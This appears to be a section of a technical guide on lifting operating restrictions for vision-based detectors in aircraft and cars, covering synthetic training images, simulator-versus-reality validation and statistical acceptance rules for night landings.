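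The best argument for leaving sufficiency to judgement is that the acceptable miss rate depends on the vehicle and its other sensors. A delivery cart at 15 km/h and a shuttle at 50 km/h need different miss rates, and a detector backed up by radar can be allowed to miss more than one that works alone. Point 1.2 of Part 4 contains a similar argument about simulators, that driving systems and simulation tools differ too much for one detailed method to suit them all. A fixed test would also encourage manufacturers to tune their systems to it.

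The manufacturer chooses the ODD, the acceptance criteria and the acceptable simulator error, so a weak authority may check only whether the file is internally consistent. Authorities may also reach different decisions on the same evidence. EU member states generally accept one another's type approvals, so a lenient decision in one can put a vehicle on roads in the others. Without an official figure, developers may also adopt one that nobody has justified, as SMIRK's developers did with their 93% target.

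The rules could specify which figures must be reported for each condition in the ODD: a miss rate, a confidence level, the number of independent real encounters and the measured difference between simulated and real results. They could leave the required values open, so that the acceptable miss rate could still depend on the vehicle. A missing count of real encounters in low sun would then be hard to overlook, and two authorities that disagreed about a file would at least be comparing the same figures.

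## Lifting a restriction with new images and real tests

An airline whose runway detector may guide landings only by day will want to use it at night too. In the invented landing record earlier, darkness and low sun ruled out 3,800 of 10,000 landings, more than haze did. To admit an excluded condition, the developer works through six steps:

1. Obtain images of the condition, from a camera, a simulator or both.
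2. Check that the synthetic ones resemble real ones in the ways that matter to the model.
3. Retrain the model on old and new images.
4. Test it on real images of the condition that nobody used in training.
5. Repeat the tests in the conditions that the ODD already permits.
6. Widen the ODD in stages, starting with the part of the condition that the tests covered best.

Synthetic images can help with the first and third steps. The benefit varies a lot, and in the published experiments it has been greater for night than for fog or rain.

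### Four ways to make the missing images

If there are too few real photographs of a condition to train on, four methods can add more:

| Method | How it works | How it can corrupt the scene | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator rendering | software draws the scene from three-dimensional models | objects in impossible places, missing effects such as drops on the lens | exact positions, even for objects that nothing in the image shows |
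| Image filter | fixed formulas alter a real photograph | daytime shadows under a night sky, unlit lamps | stay in place, but may mark objects that the filter has hidden |
| Image translation | a network repaints a real photograph in another condition | moved edges, added or erased objects | may no longer fit the repainted objects |
| Generative model | a network makes a picture or video from a text or a layout | invented or missing objects, especially in dense traffic | only as good as the model's obedience to the layout |

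Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024), in *Filling the Gaps*, used a game engine to make pictures of people on the ground as a drone would see them. The software put some of the people on top of trees, and its simulated gravity made others fall over on slopes. The researchers also removed most of the virtual trees, because people hidden behind trees had caused labelling problems in earlier work. This improved the labels but made the scenes emptier than real ones.

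Filters need few resources and leave the layout of the photograph unchanged. The night filter that Shapiro and colleagues wrote at Bosch removes 40% of the colour, dims the picture and raises each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) to the power 2.3. If a painted line has 2.7 times the pixel value of the asphalt, raising both values to that power increases the ratio to about 9.8. On a real runway at night, seen from several kilometres away, the paint fades and the lamps stand out. The filter makes the paint stand out more, and it cannot add the light of lamps that were off in the photograph.

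The main method of Shapiro and colleagues combines the other three. The driving simulator CARLA replays the same drive in clear and bad weather to produce matching pairs of images. A diffusion model, which generates images from random noise, makes these images look more like photographs and adds snow, which CARLA lacks. A translation network then learns from the pairs how to make a clear street look foggy, rainy, snowy or dark, and does the same to real photographs taken in clear conditions.

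The diffusion model drew cyclists badly, so Shapiro and colleagues blended its output with the simulator's. Buildings and sky take 90% of their appearance from the diffusion model, pedestrians and cyclists 30%, and cars and traffic lights only 10%, so the objects that a car most needs to detect keep mostly the simulator's look. This caution was justified, because adding the diffusion model's images without the translation network cut a detector's average precision on real photographs to 20.6%, from 29.9% when it was trained on CARLA's images alone. Simple filters gave 32.5%.

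*RealWeather* (2026) describes a newer attempt at translation, a model that converts driving videos between clear and bad weather without matching pairs of real videos. The model still learns from real videos, so it is less helpful to a developer who has no footage of a condition.

Accurate labels can do harm too. Fog can hide a distant runway completely, but the software still calculates a box for it. A detector trained on many such images learns to report runways in plain grey. The developer should calculate the remaining contrast for each label and drop those below a minimum.

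### Judging synthetic weather before relying on it

Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024), in *A-BDD*, proposed judging synthetic weather by whether it is realistic, both to a person and when assessed with a machine-learning model, and by whether training on it improves results on real images. They applied filters to 1,820 clear daytime street photographs from the American collection BDD100K and made 35 versions of each, with fog, sun glare and various effects of rain. They made no night versions because the filters were not designed for darkness.

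For the first question, they offer example pictures but no survey of viewers. A survey might not have helped much, since viewers clearly preferred Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog, yet it did not improve detection in real fog.

For the second question, they trained a classifier to recognise weather in real photographs from the internet. It classified 99% of the images in their best fog set as fog, but it also classified more than 91% of the images in the heavier combined-rain sets as fog. Those sets include some fog along with streaks, reflections and drops on the lens, so the result is understandable, but it should still be a warning to a developer who wants images of rain.

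A model that labels every pixel scored 50.7% on real rain before any extra training. After training on images whose only rain effect was streaks, it scored up to 52.1%. After training on the heaviest combined rain, which had the most rain effects, it scored 48.4%, lower than before the extra training.

The gain of 1.4 points is probably somewhat too high. It comes from the best of 35 sets, and for each set Assion and colleagues kept whichever of 30 training rounds scored best on the same real images they used for the reported score. In a fair test, they would have chosen the round using some rainy images and reported its score on others.

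They also looked for a quick way to predict the gain. The Fréchet inception distance measures how differently a standard network responds to two collections of pictures. Sets with a smaller distance to real rain tended to give better scores (correlation −0.77). The distance can help a developer choose between sets, but it cannot certify one, because the original training photographs, mostly without rain, were slightly closer to real rain (124.1) than the set with the best score (126.0).

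### Runways at night

The best evidence for aircraft concerns night landings. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used real photographs of landings at 27 American airports. The five researchers, three of whom work for Airbus, trained on 1,000 daytime photographs from 19 of the airports and kept the other eight airports for testing. They added 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 12, covering 199 airports, none of them among the eight test airports. In the night experiment, half of the simulated images showed night, and the training set included no real night photographs.

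They compared five ways of training the same detector. Two used only real or only simulated images. A third drew images at random from both collections, so only about one in 11 was real. A fourth used equal numbers of real and simulated images at every training step. The fifth added domain adaptation to this, with a second term in the loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{detection}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{alignment}}$$

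The alignment term measures the distance between the model's internal responses to simulated and real runways, which training then reduces. The method, called CARE, normally also weights objects by size and class. Chigot and colleagues left out the weights because they had only one class, the runway, and its shapes were fairly uniform.

The scores are average precision in percent, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, on real photographs:

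| Training images | Day, without simulated night in training | Day, with simulated night in training | Night, with simulated night in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.60 | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated only | 59.04 | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, drawn at random | 65.25 | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 64.01 | 64.73 | 42.00 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with alignment | 63.66 | 67.50 | 43.75 |

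The real-only detector never trained on simulated images, so its two day scores are the same result.

The night test set consists of 200 real photographs from the eight unfamiliar airports. This is the most important detail of the experiment, because test images from X-Plane would have shared any errors in the training images. The simulated images raised the score on these real photographs by about 28 points.

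It is less certain that the simulated *night* images produced the whole gain. The simulated collection also had ten times as many images and airports as the real one, and this variety alone could help at night. Chigot and colleagues don't report the night score of a detector trained only on simulated daylight images, which would test this. By day, the real-only and simulated-only detectors scored almost the same, so I doubt that variety explains most of the 28-point gain.

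Domain adaptation contributed little at night, where it beat random mixing by 0.37 points, a difference too small to mean much with 200 test images. It did better by day, where the aligned detector gained almost four points once its training included simulated night images.

These results would not justify night landings yet. The best night score is still almost 24 points below the same detector's day score, and average precision doesn't measure how often the detector misses. The test set is also effectively small, because, as Chigot and colleagues note, their photographs of any one airport tend to be very similar. A cautious assessor might count each airport as one scene, and eight scenes without a miss would support only a miss rate below about 31%. The experiment is still a good reason to pay for several hundred real night approaches.

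### Bad weather on real roads

For road scenes, the headline result looks better than the detailed results. Shapiro and colleagues trained a pixel-labelling model on clear photographs from the Swiss collection ACDC and on synthetic bad-weather images. The model reached an overlap score of 78.57% on ACDC's real bad-weather test images. They compare this with 77.6% for REIN, the published model they built on.

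Some of the one-point gain may come from familiarity with the camera and the roads, since this model had trained on ACDC's clear images and earlier models in such comparisons usually hadn't. Compared with a baseline trained on the same clear photographs, adding synthetic weather raised the bad-weather score on the validation images from 75.1% to 75.5%. The claim to have used no real bad-weather images needs a small correction, because Shapiro and colleagues matched colours to 20 unlabelled real frames of the relevant weather.

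Scores for each condition exist only for the validation images. The last column compares the gain from synthetic images with the gain from real bad-weather images:

| Slice | Clear photographs only | With simple filters | With all synthetic images | With real bad weather | Share of the real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 83.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 85.5 | none |
| Rain | 78.7 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 9% |
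| Snow | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 16% |
| Night | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 62% |
| Clear | 78.6 | 78.2 | 81.7 | 78.8 | not applicable |

At night, synthetic images achieved more than half of what real images did. They achieved little in rain and snow, and nothing in fog. The full set combines images from the simple filters with those from the elaborate method, but the filtered images alone did about as well in every kind of bad weather. The full set's most obvious advantage was in clear weather, where no restriction applied.

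Images of the missing condition aren't always the most useful for training, even when they are real photographs. In a separate test of object detection, Shapiro and colleagues trained detectors on clear photographs plus real photographs of one kind of bad weather. On foggy images, the detector trained with fog scored 44.6%, while those trained with rain and snow scored 51.1% and 51.4%. Perhaps the foggy streets contain fewer objects to learn from. A developer short of foggy photographs should therefore try adding real photographs of rain and snow before buying a fog simulator.

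### When the gap is altitude

Synthetic images work much better when the missing condition changes the image in a simple, known way. Rüter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center wanted a drone to check a landing site for people from any altitude between 4 and 103 metres. They assumed real training images existed only from below 70 metres. The detector's average precision was 0.27 on real images from above 70 metres, compared with 0.56 on those from below.

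They then tried to fill the gap with three kinds of synthetic images, in five different amounts, and tested again on real images at both altitudes:

| Added to the real images | Above 70 m | Below 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Real photographs, shrunk and pieced together | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| People cut out and pasted onto other aerial photographs | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
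| Scenes from the game engine | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.53 to 0.57 |

Shrinking a photograph imitates greater altitude well, because a person seen from higher up looks smaller but otherwise much the same. No comparable operation imitates fog as well, because fog changes more than the image's contrast.

The success was also limited to one place. Nearly all the photographs show the same grassy park, and Rüter and colleagues suspect that the detector learned where people usually stand in it. They trained further detectors on synthetic images alone and tested them on 60 photographs from another collection. Training on the shrunken photographs now gave the lowest score, 0.15, compared with 0.26 for the game-engine images and 0.30 for the images with pasted people. The first ranking is still the relevant one for a drone that lands only in that park.

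The column for lower altitudes shows the results of the recheck from step five. They rule out a large loss in the old conditions. A developer cannot assume this after retraining. In the runway experiment, for example, the detector trained only on simulated images lost 1.5 points on daytime images when night scenes replaced half of its daytime training scenes.

### Acubed's extension from day to night

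Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in Silicon Valley, has taken the early steps with a real aircraft. Its *Data Diversity for Machine Learning and AI* (2021) reports that Acubed's test flights had begun to include night, low cloud and sun glare. The flights covered most San Francisco Bay Area airports and approached each runway along several paths.

Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night*, a later, undated post, describes how the team extended vision-based landing to night. The team added new cameras and image processing to the aircraft and flew night missions at nearly all the local airports. To make synthetic night images, it rebuilt its runway models with lamps and carefully rendered the lighting of the airport and its surroundings. It then trained a single model on real and synthetic images from both day and night.

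The team combined real night flights with simulation from the start, which is sound practice. It also recognised that approach lights come in different patterns. A detector trained on one pattern may fail on another, so an inventory for night operations needs an entry for each.

Acubed claims that the combined model works "seamlessly in both day and night". The post gives no score, number of landings or miss rate, so an assessor could not use the claim as evidence. In *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems* (Stoschek, 2025), one slide shows synthetic data enlarging the ODD beyond the collected real data, and another shows landing guidance at dusk and night in Phoenix. Both slides carry a note that the data are examples to illustrate the principle.

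### What developers of generative driving simulators claim

Since 2025, car developers have promised much richer simulated weather using world models, which generate video of a drive and continue it according to what the car does. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, describes a model meant to simulate both common and rare situations. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis in the United States, shows simulated scenes of a drive across a lightly snow-covered Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and a flooded street with floating furniture. Its model also generates readings for the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

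Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Because of this training, the simulator can show situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. These scenes are useful for finding weaknesses, but Waymo has no recordings of its own to check them against.

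Carmakers often support such claims with pictures and measures of picture quality. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows examples of generated rain, snow and fog, and reports a Fréchet distance of 7.04 on nuScenes, a collection of real drives. This distance measures how closely the generated video resembles that collection overall. A pedestrian detector could still fail in the generated fog, or work there and fail in real fog. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists a benchmark called World-in-World with the summary that visual quality does not equal task success.

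Wayve makes a more relevant claim for GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in early studies, simulated tests closely matched results from real driving. EVMagz describes these tests as internal. It adds that Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to find out whether such models are fit for formal safety evaluation. To use GAIA-3 to lift a fog restriction, Wayve would have to show separately that simulated and real results agree in fog.

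### Whether simulated tests alone could lift a restriction

The case for relying on simulation is partly practical. Kembhavi (2025), in *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels*, a talk on Wayve's work, calls real driving "the ultimate test" but also costly and increasingly inefficient, because as systems improve and visible errors become rarer, it takes more miles to get a meaningful result. Some conditions are also too dangerous to stage, and a simulator can repeat a scene while changing only one thing.

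Sceptics answer that the argument is circular, because a developer can trust simulated night only after comparing it with real night, and by then the evidence is no longer only simulated. Supporters can reply that a simulator with a good record in many conditions deserves some trust in the next one. The disagreement is about whether a simulator that is accurate in conditions where it has been compared with reality will also be accurate in conditions where it hasn't. For fog, Mohamed and Huang's experiment is a counterexample, since better scores in simulated fog did not mean better scores in real fog.

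A compromise is to recreate some real scenes in the simulator and compare the results pair by pair. The real miss rate can then be no higher than the sum of two parts:

$$P(\text{miss in reality}) \le P(\text{miss in simulation}) + P(\text{miss in reality, find in simulation})$$

Millions of simulated scenes can give a very precise miss rate in simulation, but only real scenes can measure how often simulation and reality disagree. To show with 95% confidence that this disagreement rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 independent pairs of real and simulated scenes without a disagreement. But 299 independent real scenes without a miss would directly support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, so the simulator saves no real tests when miss rates are low.

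Simulation can reduce the number of real tests needed when misses are common. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians, and simulated and real results differ in 4% of scenes, equally often in each direction. The differences then have a variance of 0.04, a quarter of the real results' variance of 0.16. With enough simulated scenes, the developer can estimate the miss rate as precisely as with real tests alone, using a quarter as many real scenes. However, few vision systems with such a high miss rate are candidates for wider use.

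On present evidence, the sceptics are right that lifting a restriction requires real tests, at least where safety depends on a low miss rate. EU law also requires physical tests before a driverless vehicle can be approved. Tornadoes can stay excluded from the permitted operating conditions. Simulators are still valuable for finding failures. If a detector misses pedestrians in simulated snow, the developer has good reason to keep the restriction on snow while investigating the cause.

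### An acceptance rule for night landings

For the invented runway detector, the target is a miss rate below 1% on clear, dry nights. The developer and the assessor could agree on these conditions before testing starts:

| Item | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Real night approaches | 299 without a miss, or 473 with at most one, at the confidence cut-off used in service |
| Choice of approaches | drawn at random from the planned night landings at 30 airports |
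| Separation | no image from these flights used for training, tuning or choosing the model |
| False alarms | no more per approach than by day |
| Daylight | the new version finds the runway in recordings of 299 earlier day approaches |
| Synthetic images | any number in training, none counted towards the 299 |

If the detector fails, the developer may retrain it but must then fly new approaches. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same recordings would be even worse, because the developer would gradually fit the detector to them. The same happens with the stored daylight recordings, so someone has to add new ones periodically.

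An average over 30 airports can hide one bad airport. With about ten approaches each, a runway that the detector always misses would show up at once, but ten clean approaches to one airport support only a miss rate below 26% there. It therefore makes sense to widen the ODD gradually:

1. The detector runs on night flights without guiding anyone, while the crew lands by other means. These flights supply the 299 approaches.
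2. The detector may guide landings on clear, dry nights at the 30 tested airports, with a pilot supervising.
3. The developer tests one approach at each of 59 further airports, chosen at random. If the detector finds every runway, fewer than 5% of the airports in that pool are likely to cause a miss, and the ODD can include the pool.
4. Night with rain goes back to the first of the six steps, because the tests covered neither wet asphalt nor drops on the lens.

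Each stage changes the written restriction, and the old limits may not carry over. The 31 km visibility limit came from the contrast of a runway in daylight. At night the detector relies on lamps, so the night limit has to come from the night tests. Permission to operate at night doesn't cover dusk. If the day permission ends with the sun 10° above the horizon and the night permission begins with it 12° below, the detector stays off in between, for about an hour and a half at the equator and longer elsewhere.

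The developer also has to retrain the run-time monitor. A monitor trained only on daylight images will treat every night image as unfamiliar and stop the approach. Retraining it on night images may make it more tolerant of dark, blurred images by day, so the developer has to repeat the monitor's tests too.

Finally, the operator needs a rule for withdrawing the permission. If a detector has a miss rate of exactly 1%, a rule that suspends night landings after the first miss has a 63% chance of being triggered within 100 landings. The chance of four or more misses is less than 2%. If the pilot can easily handle a single miss, it is reasonable to restore the ban and investigate after four misses in 100 landings.
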